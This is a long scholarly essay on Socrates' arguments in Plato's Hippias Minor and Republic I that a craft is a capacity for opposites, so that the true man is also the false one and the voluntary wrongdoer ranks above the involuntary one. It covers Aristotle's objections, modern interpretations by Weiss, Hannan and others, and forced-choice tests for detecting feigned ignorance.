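# Craft as a capacity for opposites in Plato's Hippias Minor and Republic I

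## The two passages and the question they raise

Plato, writing in Athens in the fourth century BC, twice made his character Socrates argue that a person skilled at something is also skilled at its opposite. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that the person best able to tell the truth about a subject is also best able to lie about it, and then that people who do a thing badly on purpose are better than people who do it badly by accident. In the first book of the *Republic*, he argues that a good guardian of money is also a good thief. He applies both arguments to justice. If justice is a skill like the others, the just person seems to be the one best equipped to commit injustice. In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates even concludes that anyone who does wrong on purpose must be a good person, though he then admits that he cannot accept this.

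The trouble comes from a general question about whether being able to do something well includes any inclination to do it well. A doctor's training does not seem to include one. It would serve a poisoner too, and presumably something other than medical skill keeps most doctors from poisoning anyone. Justice is harder to think about in this way, because someone who knew exactly how to act justly but had no wish to do so would not ordinarily count as just. So either justice is not much like a skill, or the ordinary picture of skill leaves something out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis raises a similar question about intelligence as a whole, since it holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

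### The *Hippias Minor*

The speakers in Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926) are Socrates, Hippias of Elis and Eudicus, who mostly keeps the other two talking. Hippias was a sophist, one of the travelling teachers who charged for lessons in subjects from rhetoric to mathematics. He has just given a public speech about Homer, and most of the crowd has left. Eudicus asks Socrates why he has neither praised the speech nor criticized it.

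Plato makes fun of Hippias's vanity. Hippias says he has never met anyone better than himself at anything, and Socrates remembers hearing him boast that he once went to Olympia wearing only things he had made himself, including his ring and sandals, and carrying his own epics and tragedies. Socrates can therefore take his examples of expertise from Hippias himself. Ravi Sharma, who published a new edition of the dialogue in 2025, thinks Plato chose Hippias because he has mastered a great many crafts but has no sophisticated idea of what a craft of being good would be. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's notice of that edition, *Plato's Hippias Minor* (2026), adds that Plato may also have wanted him as an interpreter of Homer.

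The conversation starts with Homer. Eudicus's father used to say that the *Iliad* is a finer poem than the *Odyssey* by as much as Achilles is a finer man than Odysseus, and Socrates asks Hippias which of the two heroes he thinks is better. Hippias answers that Homer made Achilles the bravest of the Greeks at Troy and Odysseus the wiliest, and he agrees that by "wily" he means false. As evidence he quotes Achilles telling Odysseus how much he hates a man who hides one thing in his heart and says another. This is poor evidence, because Achilles is talking about Agamemnon, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* points out, and does not accuse Odysseus of lying.

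Socrates also objects that Achilles himself says things that turn out false. Achilles tells Odysseus that he will sail home in the morning, then tells Ajax that he will wait in his camp for Hector, and he never even drags a ship to the water. Hippias replies that Achilles spoke falsely against his will, because the army's misfortunes forced him to stay, whereas Odysseus lies deliberately. This reply shifts the dispute from epic poetry to ethics. Hippias takes it as obvious that the deliberate liar is the worse man. Socrates says that he currently thinks the opposite, though his opinion keeps changing, and he describes his present view as an attack of an illness.

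Scholars generally place the dialogue early in Plato's career, with a group of short works similar in style and doctrine. In these works Socrates treats the soul as a unity and does not divide it into reason and other parts, as he later does in the *Republic*.

Whether Plato wrote it at all was once a live question. The best external evidence comes from Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, who criticises "the proof in the Hippias" that the same man is false and true. He also mentions its claim that the willing wrongdoer is better, and picks out the example of limping on purpose. All of this is in the surviving dialogue, so there is little doubt that Aristotle had read it. He does not name its author, however. (The word "Plato" in W. D. Ross's English version of the passage seems to be the translator's addition.)

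Benjamin Jowett, the Victorian translator, gave that silence considerable weight in the notes to his *Lesser Hippias* (Project Gutenberg edition, 1999), an older English title for the same work. Several of Plato's contemporaries wrote Socratic dialogues, short works are the easiest to forge, and Jowett thought a clever imitator could have written this one. But Aristotle spent the last twenty years of Plato's life around Plato's school, and he never credits a passage from the surviving dialogues to anyone else. Jowett concluded in favour of the dialogue's authenticity, and he was right not to count its shocking conclusion against it, since Plato often has Socrates argue for things that he may not believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article has a section on doubts about the longer *Hippias Major* but raises none about this dialogue.

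### *Republic* I

Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930) is much longer, but its first book has much in common with the early dialogues. Cephalus, a rich old man, tells Socrates that the chief use of money is to let a decent person die without having cheated anyone and without debts to gods or men. Socrates draws from this the definition that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received, and he immediately offers a counterexample. If a friend lends someone weapons, goes mad and then demands them back, it would not be just to return them. Cephalus agrees, but his son Polemarchus interrupts to defend the definition, citing the poet Simonides. Cephalus leaves him the argument and goes to attend a sacrifice.

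Simonides held that it is just to give each person what is due. Under questioning, Polemarchus explains that friends owe each other good and enemies owe each other harm. Socrates then asks what the art of medicine gives, and to what, and Polemarchus says it gives drugs, food and drink to bodies. Cookery gives seasoning to meat. When Socrates asks the same about the art called justice, Polemarchus says that it gives benefits to friends and harms to enemies. By now he has accepted that justice is one art among others, though nobody has argued for it. This allows Socrates to ask what the just person is skilled at, and so to conclude that the just person is a kind of thief.

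In his notes, Shorey calls Polemarchus's definition the formula of traditional Greek morality and credits Plato with being the first to get beyond it. In the *Crito*, set in prison before his execution, Socrates holds that one must never do wrong, even in return for a wrong. Shorey also connects the passage about the thief with the *Hippias Minor*, because both depend on treating a craft as a capacity for opposites, that is, a single ability to produce either of two contrary results, such as health and disease.

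### The Greek terms

*Techne*, here translated "craft", is a teachable body of practical knowledge with its own subject. Medicine, navigation, archery and even calculation are crafts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the shorter works, Socrates expects an expert to be able to name teachers and pupils, define the field and explain its aim. *Episteme*, "knowledge", is systematic understanding of a subject. The English words suggest a split between practice and theory, and the Encyclopedia's *Episteme and Techne* warns that this may bring in modern assumptions. Voula Tsouna (2022), in *Socrates and Critias Debate the Technê Analogy*, finds that Socrates uses the two words interchangeably in one stretch of the *Charmides*, another early dialogue. He moves between them just as freely in the *Hippias Minor*.

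Socrates defines a person with *dunamis*, "power", as one who "does what he wishes at the time when he wishes", leaving aside illness and similar obstacles. His example is that Hippias can write the name "Socrates" when he wants to. The definition doesn't limit what a person may wish to do, so Hippias, who can spell the name correctly whenever he likes, can presumably also misspell it whenever he likes. *Being Good at Being Bad* (2022), a chapter on the dialogue in the *Cambridge Companion to Plato*, extends this idea and reads Socrates as making power, rather than its exercise, central to ethics.

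The same chapter uses archery to illustrate the next pair of words, *hekon* ("voluntary") and *akon* ("involuntary"). An expert archer can make sure of missing the target, while a beginner who is trying to miss may hit it by accident. In these arguments, voluntary error is getting something wrong on purpose, and involuntary error is getting it wrong through ignorance or inability. In ordinary use the words also had to do with blame, and Hippias understands them this way when he points out that the laws treat deliberate wrongs much more severely. Sharma's edition attributes much of the quarrel to this difference, with Hippias using the words in the ordinary way and Socrates in his own way. The reviewer reasonably wanted more evidence that Plato cared about such a clash of usage, since nobody in the dialogue remarks on it.

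*Agathos*, "good", was one of the two most general words of praise in Greek, and the related noun *arete*, usually translated "virtue", covered any excellence that leads to success. A person could be good at sums, a good runner or simply a good man, and Socrates uses the word in all these ways in the *Hippias Minor*. English is nearly as loose, though English speakers notice that a good liar need not be a good person. In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates explains how a good doctor might become a bad one, and then says that a good man might become bad "in the same way". Much of the dispute about the *Hippias Minor* is about whether Socrates is entitled to move from skill to character like this.

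### Why Socrates compares virtue with crafts

Socrates constantly reasons about virtue as if it were a craft, a practice scholars call the craft analogy. In the early dialogues, the usual models for the knowledge that makes people good are medicine, architecture and geometry, according to *Plato's Epistemology* (2020). Tsouna also collects humbler examples, such as cobblers and weavers. At his trial, Socrates argues that only the horse-trainer does horses any good while most people harm them, and that he may be to the Athenians what the trainer is to horses. Later in *Republic* I, he argues that a true ruler looks to the good of the subjects, as a doctor does to that of patients. He rarely gives a reason for thinking that virtue is like a craft.

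The comparison between virtue and craft is attractive because a craft has experts, and we can tell who they are. They can explain what they do and teach it to others, and everyone else benefits from having them. If virtue worked like that, questions about how to live would have answers, and somebody might be able to give them. In the *Crito* Socrates says that he would defer to an expert on right and wrong as one defers to a doctor about the body, but he has no such expert and has to decide for himself.

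Scholars disagree about how far Socrates believes in the analogy. On the traditional reading, which Tsouna sets out, he uses it to support the view that virtue is a kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article reports that many scholars now think he uses it mainly to attack the sophists. Crafts are teachable, and the sophists claimed to teach virtue, but Socrates gravely doubted that anyone could. Sharma disagrees with this reading, at least for the *Hippias Minor*, and takes Socrates to be committed to a moral craft and to be setting out a puzzle that this commitment creates. If Socrates is only borrowing the analogy, the conclusion that the good person does wrong on purpose is a problem for Hippias, who has agreed to every step, but if Socrates believes in the analogy, he has to deal with that conclusion himself.

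### No one does wrong willingly

Socrates has a further reason to be uncomfortable, because elsewhere he holds that no one does wrong willingly. In the *Protagoras* he says that no wise man thinks anybody ever errs willingly, and later that it is not in human nature to go after what one thinks is evil in preference to the good. Socrates need not deny that thieves mean to take the money. He claims that they take it because they mistakenly think that doing so is good. All wrongdoing therefore comes from ignorance and is involuntary. Plato keeps to this view from the *Apology* to the *Laws*, his last work, and Socrates concludes from it at his trial that wrongdoers need teaching more than punishment.

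In the *Hippias Minor*, though, Socrates compares voluntary wrongdoers with involuntary ones as if both existed, and he ranks the voluntary ones higher. He concludes that the person who does wrong voluntarily, "if there be such a man", is the good man. *The Sage and the Sophist* reports that O'Brien took the quoted words as an allusion to the doctrine that there is no such man. If he is right, Socrates has not contradicted himself, but it is then less clear why, when Hippias refuses to agree, Socrates answers that he cannot agree with himself either. Jowett could not decide whether the dialogue was meant to assert the Socratic paradox or overthrow it.

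In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates argues that a craft makes people good at injustice, but in the *Gorgias* (trans. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3*, 1925) he looks to a craft to keep them from it. He and his opponent Callicles agree that people need power, not just the wish, to protect themselves from being wronged. Socrates then asks whether not wanting to do wrong is enough to avoid doing it, or whether a person also needs "some power or art." He reminds Callicles of the earlier conclusion that no one wants to do wrong. Since people do wrong anyway, not wanting to can hardly be enough, and the craft would have to supply whatever is missing.

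## Why a reliable liar must know the truth

In the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates reaches his claim about wrongdoing through an argument about lying. Hippias has said that Achilles is true and Odysseus false, and he thinks it would be strange for the same person to be both. Socrates sets out to show that the true man and the false man are the same. Since nobody can ask Homer what he meant, Hippias agrees to answer for Homer as well as himself.

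Socrates first asks whether false people are like the sick, who lack the power to do things. Hippias says that false people have plenty of power, especially to deceive. He agrees that they deceive through shrewdness, not stupidity, and when asked whether they are intelligent, he says that they are, by Zeus, too much so. He is trying to condemn liars, but Socrates uses each claim about how dangerous they are as another premise.

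### The argument in steps

Plato spreads the argument over several pages of question and answer. Without the repetitions it goes roughly like this:

1. False people have the power to deceive. They know what they are doing, and they are wise in the matters in which they are false.
2. So a person who is ignorant and has no power to speak falsely is not a false person.
3. A person has power if he does what he wishes when he wishes.
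4. Someone who is good at sums can say truly what 3 × 700 is whenever he wishes. He can also give a false answer every time, if he wishes to do that.
5. Someone who is ignorant of sums can't. When he wishes to speak falsely he will often tell the truth by accident, because he doesn't know what the truth is.
6. Some people are false about numbers.
7. Whoever is false about numbers must therefore be good at sums.
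8. The person who is good at sums also has the most power to tell the truth about them, and so is the true person.
9. So the same person is both true and false about numbers, and the true person is no better than the false one.

Hippias accepts all this, though at the end he adds "at least in this field".

Under the definition in the third step, a person has power only if he gets the result he wants, and gets it because he wants it. This keeps luck out of the argument. A beginner who tries to give the right answer and gets it wrong has not shown a power to speak falsely, because he did not wish to say something false. A beginner who tries to be wrong and happens to be right has not shown that power either.

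Socrates then repeats the argument for geometry and astronomy, two more of Hippias's subjects. The good geometer is the most able to speak both truly and falsely about diagrams, and if anyone is false about the stars, it will be the good astronomer. Finally, he invites Hippias to look through all the crafts, including his own engraving, weaving and shoemaking, and to find one where the true man and the false man are different people. Hippias can't think of one "offhand". Socrates tells him he never will, and teases him for forgetting to use his famous art of memory.

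Three examples and a dare do not prove the general claim, and the examples are all of one kind. People who practise arithmetic, geometry or astronomy spend much of their time giving answers, so doing the work badly is nearly the same as saying something false. A cobbler, however, can either lie about his sandals or make bad ones on purpose, and Socrates doesn't explain which of these would make him a "false" cobbler. The argument about 3 × 700 doesn't cover deliberately making a bad sandal.

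Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, also finds this idea in the *Crito*, so Socrates does not seem to have invented it just to embarrass Hippias. When Crito complains that the majority can do people the greatest evils, Socrates replies that he wishes they could, because then they could also do the greatest goods. As it is, they can do neither and act at random, like the man who can't do sums.

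### How often the ignorant hit on the truth

Socrates says that an ignorant man who wants to speak falsely will often tell the truth by accident. This is plainly wrong for 3 × 700. A man who knows nothing about multiplication and names a random whole number from 1 to 10,000 has one chance in 10,000 of saying 2,100. If he wants to say something false, he will almost always succeed without Hippias's skill.

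Questions with only two possible answers are different. Suppose that someone puts ten yes-or-no questions to the same man, such as whether 3 × 700 is more than 2,000, and that he wants to get every one of them wrong. If he guesses, he has one chance in two on each, so he will get all ten wrong once in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, attempts. The expert will do it every time. More generally, if each question has *k* possible answers and only one is right, a guesser gets *n* questions in a row wrong with probability ((*k* − 1)/*k*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten questions the figures are:

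| Possible answers to each question | Chance that a guesser gets all ten wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

To be sure of speaking falsely, a person must know that at least one answer is false. If there are only two possible answers, someone who knows which is false also knows which is true. But when there are thousands, a person can reliably answer falsely without knowing the truth. For example, a child who knows only that 3 × 700 is more than ten can do so by always saying "four".

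Socrates could reply that the expert still has the *most* power to speak falsely, since he never fails and the guesser occasionally does. That is true, and it is all Hippias agrees to about the ignorant man and his sums. But when Socrates turns to geometry, he calls the bad geometer "powerless" to speak falsely, and he needs this stronger claim to show that only experts count as false.

Knowledge helps more when the liar wants somebody to believe him. Nobody will believe that three times 700 is four. A merchant who wants to overcharge for three bales at 700 drachmas each needs a figure slightly above the right one, which is easier to find if he knows the right one. Socrates doesn't use this point, because he discusses only saying false things, not whether anyone believes them.

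### Catching people who pretend not to know

Forensic psychiatrists and psychologists use questions with two possible answers to catch people who feign ignorance. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a 41-year-old theft suspect in Japan who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. Given a 100-yen coin and a set of two 10-yen coins and a 50-yen coin, he chose the second. He got more than ten such questions wrong in a row, and someone who couldn't add would get ten wrong in a row about once in a thousand attempts. Tsuji concluded from this consistency that the suspect could add, which makes him an example of the good calculator in Socrates' argument.

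A person can also be wrong every time because he is following a bad rule. Someone who sincerely thought that more coins always meant more money would have failed Tsuji's first two questions. Tsuji therefore varied the sets, so that the more valuable one sometimes had more coins and sometimes fewer.

The same method works for memory. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, reports the case of Randy, a 29-year-old who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing about it. Investigators reconstructed the killing from blood spatter, wounds and other physical evidence, and kept the details from him and his lawyer. A panel of ten forensic psychologists helped weed out questions where one answer looked more plausible than the other. Randy then had to choose between two answers to each of 20 questions, one of them about how many of the wounds were in the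 chest and how many in the neck. He got 14 wrong. Jelicic calculates that a guesser would do this badly less than 6 percent of the time, and infers that there was less than a 6 percent chance the amnesia was genuine.

That inference is a mistake. A man with no memory of the crime would score that badly roughly six percent of the time, but the probability that Randy was such a man also depends on the other evidence. There was a good deal of it, including a high score on a questionnaire for feigned symptoms, and the court did not believe him. But 14 wrong out of 20 is fairly weak evidence by itself. In *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia*, Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues (2019) recount a more convincing case from the earlier literature. A man charged with murdering his wife claimed to have lost his memory. His examiners gave him a list of 20 words, then asked him to pick out each one from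 a pair. He picked 3 correctly. Someone guessing would do that badly about once in 780 attempts.

Many people who feign ignorance are more careful than this. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, put the detection rate in laboratory studies at only 40 to 60 percent, because nearly half of feigners mix right and wrong answers to look like guessers. In their own experiment, 73 students with normal colour vision used this strategy to feign red-green colour-blindness, answering 100 questions about which of two squares was green. In the standard version of the test, they tended to switch between right and wrong answers more often than real guessers would, which distinguished them from computer-simulated guessers better than chance, though far from perfectly.

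These students knew every answer and could have been wrong every time if they had wished, but they couldn't quite pass for people who didn't know. Hippias had said at the start that false people are wise "in just this, deception". Socrates replaces that wisdom, without saying so, with knowledge of whatever subject the lie is about. The students had that knowledge but not much skill at deception. Some excellent mathematicians must also be bad at misleading people.

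### Saying what is false and saying what one thinks is false

So far a lie has meant a false statement made on purpose. But in the lines that Hippias quoted, Achilles hates insincerity, and an insincere man may say something true. Suppose a trader believes that 3 × 700 is 2,400, wants to cheat his customer, and says 2,100. He has said what he believes to be false, but it is correct. Most people would call him dishonest but unlucky. For Socrates, he is the ignorant man who wished to speak falsely and failed.

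Greek makes it easy to overlook the difference between speaking falsely and lying. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, reports Gregory Vlastos's observation that *pseudes*, the word for "false" throughout the argument, can mean "liar" but need not. A person can make a false statement without intending anyone to believe it.

The difference matters because insincerity takes no expertise. To say the opposite of what he believes, a person only needs to know what he believes. The trader with the mistaken sum can be insincere about arithmetic as often as he likes, so if "false" means "insincere", ignorant people can be false after all and the argument fails at its second step. If "false" means "given to saying false things on purpose", the argument gets further, but it is no longer about quite the same man that Achilles hates. In a forced-choice test, too, a person can be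 insincere without saying anything false. If Tsuji's suspect had really confused the values of the coins with each other and tried to answer wrongly, he would have got every question right.

### Being able to lie and being a liar

Aristotle objects in the *Metaphysics* that being able to lie does not make someone a liar, even if Socrates is right that lying well takes knowledge. The objection comes in a chapter on the senses of "false". A dream or a sketch is false because it looks like something it is not, and an account is false when somebody applies it to the wrong thing, as when someone defines a triangle as a circle. A false man is one who is "ready at and fond of such accounts" and uses them purely for their own sake. Aristotle therefore thinks that the proof in the *Hippias* is misleading, because Socrates assumes that whoever can deceive is false, which would make anyone with knowledge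 a false man.

The objection is good, but Aristotle's definition is a little awkward. Someone who lies only for money does not love lying for its own sake, so perhaps he isn't a false man by Aristotle's standard, though Hippias would surely call him one. Odysseus, who generally lies to get something, might not count as a false man either. Aristotle also adds that the false man is good at impressing false accounts on other people, which is an ability, and ability is what Socrates was talking about. Aristotle presumably means that a false man has the fondness as well as the skill, and his general theory of how abilities differ from traits of character would support this.

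Charles Kahn locates the error more precisely, in a passage that Stefou quotes. Hippias agrees more than once that nobody can be a liar without the capacity to lie, and this leads him to think that the capacity is enough to make someone a liar. All burglars can open windows, but it doesn't follow that everyone who can open a window is a burglar. Socrates makes the same mistake when he says that *if* anyone is false about astronomy, it will be the good astronomer, then drops the "if" and concludes that the same man will be true and false.

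In a 1968 article, J. J. Mulhern traced the confusion to two kinds of word, those that describe a person's *tropos* (how he typically behaves) and those that describe his *dunamis* (power). *Polytropos*, the Greek for "wily", contains *tropos*. Homer uses it of Odysseus in the first line of the *Odyssey*, where it probably means "much-travelled", but Hippias takes it to mean something like "shifty" and treats it as equivalent to "false". His view matched popular opinion. According to Levystone, in *La figure d'Ulysse chez les Socratiques*, most Athenians at the end of the fifth century scorned Odysseus as the model of an unscrupulous politician, while Socrates' leading followers admired him.

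On Mulhern's account, "false" first describes how Odysseus habitually behaves. Once Hippias agrees that the false are those who are "wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods", the word describes what Odysseus is able to do. Socrates then treats skill in arithmetic or astronomy sometimes as a power and sometimes as a way of behaving. He shows that one man has two abilities, but concludes that the man has two opposite characters.

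### Weiss's defence of the argument

Weiss (1981), in *Ο 'Αγαθός As ΌΔυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (roughly, "the good man as the able man"), replied that no such switch takes place, because the words name abilities throughout. In her view, *polytropos* described what Odysseus was capable of rather than his habits, despite containing the word *tropos*. To find out what Hippias means by "the false", Socrates asks whether they are those who are wise and powerful in uttering falsehoods, and Hippias says yes. From then on, "the false man" is short for "the man skilled at lying", and "the true man" for "the man skilled at speaking truthfully". "Good" means good at the subject, since Hippias has agreed that he is the best at sums as well as the wisest and most powerful.

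It then follows that the person most skilled at telling the truth about sums is also the most skilled at lying about them, which is hardly a paradox. Kahn's objection no longer applies, because Socrates is not concluding anything about what the skilled person usually does. Weiss takes him to mean only that ignorant people can't be skilled liars, so he doesn't have to deny that they can lie. The man who picks a random figure for 3 × 700 is also less of a problem on this reading, since he may say something false nearly every time without anyone thinking him skilled.

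On this reading, the argument targets Hippias's description of Achilles as both "true" and "simple". If a true man is one skilled at speaking truthfully, he is equally skilled at lying. That makes him as wily as anybody, so Achilles can't be both true and simple. Hannan calls Weiss the first and most notable of the scholars who defend the dialogue's arguments as valid, against an older tradition, including Mulhern, that found equivocation in them.

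Robin Waterfield, whose criticism Stefou summarizes, thought that Weiss had made the conclusion too tame. If Socrates is talking only about ability, he can show at most that a person who is able to lie is better than one who isn't. Waterfield believed Plato meant something more shocking, that a person who deliberately uses a talent for deceit is better than one who does not. At this point Socrates says only that the true man is no better than the false. But Waterfield is right that Weiss's reading leaves something out. Hippias did say yes at the crucial moment, and Weiss can fairly hold him to it, but it is hard to believe that he had only skill in mind when he quoted Achilles on hateful deceivers, since people don't usually hate a man for something he could do but never does.

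The argument is valid if it is about abilities, but it leaves Hippias's original opinion more or less intact, because Odysseus may still be the one who lies even if Achilles is equally capable of it. Socrates then searches Achilles's speeches for actual falsehoods, which seems unnecessary if he has already proved that the two men are alike. Weiss explains that Socrates is looking for signs of skill and knows that people also say false things out of ignorance, so he has to show that Achilles spoke falsely on purpose.

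## Whether erring on purpose is better than erring by accident

Hippias has said that Achilles spoke falsely against his will and Odysseus on purpose. Socrates replies that Odysseus is then the better man, because voluntary liars have just turned out to be better than involuntary ones. Nobody had said this explicitly, but it follows from the earlier argument that someone who gets 3 × 700 wrong on purpose is better at arithmetic than someone who gets it wrong by accident.

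Hippias protests, asking how people who plan harm and do wrong on purpose could be better than people who do wrong unintentionally. He says we readily forgive someone who did wrong without knowing it, and the laws are much more severe towards those who meant to. Weiss points out that Hippias introduced injustice here, since the two men had been discussing false statements until then. Socrates takes it up at once, saying that people who injure others, cheat and do wrong voluntarily seem to him better than those who do so involuntarily. He blames this opinion on their previous argument.

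Hannan argues that Hippias and Socrates do not contradict each other here, because Hippias is talking about whom we forgive and Socrates about who is better. A judge may give a heavy sentence to a locksmith who burgles a house, and let off a drunk who walked in by mistake, without doubting that the locksmith is better with locks. At his own trial Socrates relies on much the same distinction as Hippias when he says that if he has corrupted anyone, he did it involuntarily and should not have been prosecuted. But Hippias surely thinks that the laws are harsher on the deliberate wrongdoer *because* he is a worse man. If Socrates disagrees, he needs another explanation for the harshness, and he doesn't offer one.

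When Hippias complains that Socrates always causes confusion and seems to be making trouble, Socrates jokes that he doesn't do it voluntarily, since then he would be clever, and that by Hippias's own rule he deserves forgiveness. The Greek verb for making trouble here is *kakourgein*. Weiss finds it in only two other places in the dialogue, once for the harm liars do and once for the evil a soul does on purpose.

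### From runners to souls

Socrates proposes to settle the question with simple cases, starting with running. Running well means running fast, and running badly means running slowly. Of two people who run slowly, the one who does so on purpose is the better runner. Socrates also gets Hippias to agree that running is a kind of action, so a good runner who runs slowly on purpose is voluntarily doing something bad and disgraceful. "Disgraceful" is a strong word for running slowly, but Socrates will need it when he comes to injustice. Hippias accepts that the person who does this involuntarily is worse, but limits his agreement by adding "in running".

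Likewise, a wrestler who falls on purpose is better than one who falls by accident. In physical exercise generally, a strong man performs feebly and a graceful man takes ugly postures only by choice. The better voice is the one whose owner sings out of tune on purpose.

Socrates then asks whether Hippias would rather possess good things or bad ones, and from here on he mostly asks what one would choose to own. Hippias would choose feet that limp voluntarily and eyes that see dimly only when he intends it. He grants that the parts of himself that do badly on purpose are better, "in matters of that sort", and Socrates extends the point to the ears, the nose and the rest. With a good rudder, a man steers badly only if he means to. The same is true of bows, lyres and flutes, and of horses and dogs, since one rides a good-natured horse badly only by choice.

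The last examples are minds. An archer's mind that misses on purpose is better than one that misses by accident, though Hippias again adds a limit, "in the case of archery". The mind that harms patients deliberately is the one with more medical knowledge. Socrates generalizes to music and all the other arts and sciences, and Hippias says "Apparently". We would even prefer to own slaves whose minds go wrong on purpose, because they would be better fitted for their work. Fowler translates *psyche* as "spirit" for the horse, "mind" for the archer and "soul" for the just person, but Plato uses the same word for all three, so Socrates can present his question about our own souls as one more of the same kind.

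Socrates then asks whether our own soul will be better if it does evil voluntarily rather than involuntarily. Hippias says it would be terrible if voluntary wrongdoers were better. Socrates answers that they appear so from what he and Hippias have said, and Hippias replies, "Not to me." Hannan takes the limits Hippias set earlier as a sign that he saw where the questions were going and was nervous about it.

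Socrates' first example has a flaw that the sums did not have. A poor runner can run slowly on purpose as easily as a good one, so doing it doesn't show that someone runs well. Socrates must mean by a voluntarily slow runner someone who could have run fast if he had wished. Then his claim is true, but it amounts to little more than saying that people who can run fast are better runners than people who can't. The other cases are similar. Feet that limp voluntarily can walk properly whenever their owner wants them to, so Hippias isn't choosing a limp when he chooses them.

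Ranking the deliberate wrongdoer above the accidental one is less scandalous than it sounds, and Weiss thinks much of the scandal comes from confusing the wrongdoer with the wrong. Paul Shorey summarized the dialogue's paradox as saying that it is better to do wrong knowingly than unknowingly. Weiss objects that this does not follow, because Socrates ranks the people and treats a slow lap as equally bad whoever runs it.

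### The argument about justice

After Hippias's refusal, Socrates starts again from the nature of justice. The argument is short, and Hippias agrees to every step except the last:

1. Justice is a power, or knowledge, or both.
2. If it is a power, the more powerful soul is more just, since they have found that such a soul is better.
3. If it is knowledge, the wiser soul is more just and the more ignorant soul more unjust.
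4. If it is both, the soul that has both is more just.
5. The more powerful and wiser soul is better, and has more power to do both fine and disgraceful things in every kind of action.
6. So when it does disgraceful things, it does them voluntarily, through power and craft, and one or both of these belong to justice.
7. To do injustice is to do something bad, and to refrain from injustice is to do something good.
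8. So the better soul, when it does injustice, will do it voluntarily, and the bad soul will do it involuntarily.
9. A good man has a good soul, and a bad man has a bad one.
10. So whoever voluntarily does disgraceful and unjust things, "if there be such a man", is the good man.

The classicist W. K. C. Guthrie wondered why Hippias agrees to the first step so quickly. He suggested that it might rest on an earlier admission that nobody can perform an action without the power and skill to do it. Weiss replies that Hippias never admitted this. The ignorant man in the argument about sums tells the truth by accident, without any skill. In her view, Socrates means that justice is a power or knowledge in the soul, and that people's fine and disgraceful deeds correspond to it. This explains the step but gives Hippias no reason to accept it.

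The next steps don't follow. Cookery is a kind of knowledge, but someone who knows more isn't necessarily a better cook, since the extra knowledge may be about astronomy. Similarly, if justice is a particular power, a soul is more just only if it has more of that power. The argument can survive this objection if Socrates means that the soul is powerful and wise in matters of justice, since such a soul would still be well equipped for injustice.

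Hannan notices that Socrates changes his wording in the sixth step. He has been asking whether justice is *episteme* (knowledge), but he then says that the soul does disgraceful things through power and *techne* (craft). She infers that he is uneasy about treating real knowledge as something a person could misuse. Weiss and Stefou think that he has only swapped one word for the other. They are probably right. A single change of word is weak evidence of unease, Socrates had just spoken of "arts and sciences" together without distinguishing them, and he goes on to say that the power and craft in question belong to justice.

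By the eighth step, Socrates has said that good souls do injustice voluntarily and bad souls do it involuntarily. It follows that anyone who does injustice voluntarily has a good soul, but only if every soul is either good or bad. Socrates leaves out people who are somewhere in between, as most people presumably are.

Socrates also needs it to be true that bad souls never do injustice voluntarily. Suppose a man has borrowed a sword and keeps it out of spite, not knowing that its owner has gone mad. He wanted to act unjustly but, by what Socrates says in the *Republic*, he has done the right thing. He is like the ignorant man who wants to give a wrong answer and happens to give the right one, 2,100. But such accidents must be rare, because there are many ways to treat people badly. A spiteful man who has never thought about justice can reliably wrong his neighbours. Socrates could insist that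 he does so involuntarily, because he could not have acted justly if he had wished to. But the man means to do what he does, and the laws Hippias has in mind would punish him for it.

Hippias's last words, in Fowler's translation, are "I cannot agree with you, Socrates, in that." Hannan prefers a version by Jones and Sharma in which Hippias says he does not know how he is to agree. This version is closer to the Greek and makes him sound less defiant. He still thinks the conclusion is wrong, or at least can't bring himself to accept it, but he can no longer say which step he should have refused.

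### Better at something, or simply better

Many scholars think the trouble lies in the word "better". A better runner is only better at running, whereas the good man in the conclusion sounds like a morally good man. According to Weiss, Hoerber held in *Plato's Lesser Hippias* (1962) that Socrates confuses two Greek words for "better", *ameinon* and *beltion*, of which only the second has moral overtones. Weiss finds this hard to believe, because Socrates also uses *beltion* of instruments such as rudders, which have no moral qualities. Rosamond Sprague, also in 1962, traced the mistake to a series of small moves from "powerful to do evil" to "powerful", and then to "morally better".

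Guthrie and Mulhern found a second ambiguity, in "voluntary". The word can mean that an act is in a man's power or that he wants to do it. The runner in Socrates' example must be slow voluntarily in the first sense to count as a good runner, but when Hippias talks about punishing voluntary wrongdoers, he means people who wanted to do what they did.

If there is a fallacy, scholars disagree about whether Plato knew of it. Hoerber and Sprague thought he put the ambiguities there deliberately, Hoerber because he took the confusion to be a challenge to the reader. Gregory Vlastos, whom Stefou quotes, saw no reason to think Plato had yet found the source of the problem, which Vlastos took to be the difference between superior skill and superior character. The text seems to fit Hoerber and Sprague slightly better. Hippias keeps saying "in running" and "in the case of archery", and Plato would have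 had little reason to give him those lines if he had missed the difference between being good at something and being good.

Hannan denies that "better" is ambiguous. In her view it means better in some domain throughout the argument. If a runner took a bribe to lose, we might call him corrupt, but he would still be a better runner than someone who lost because he was slow. Likewise, the voluntary wrongdoer is better in the domain of justice. Weiss had given a similar answer to Sprague, who complained that Socrates names nothing for the good man to be skilled at except being a man. Weiss replied that Socrates names justice.

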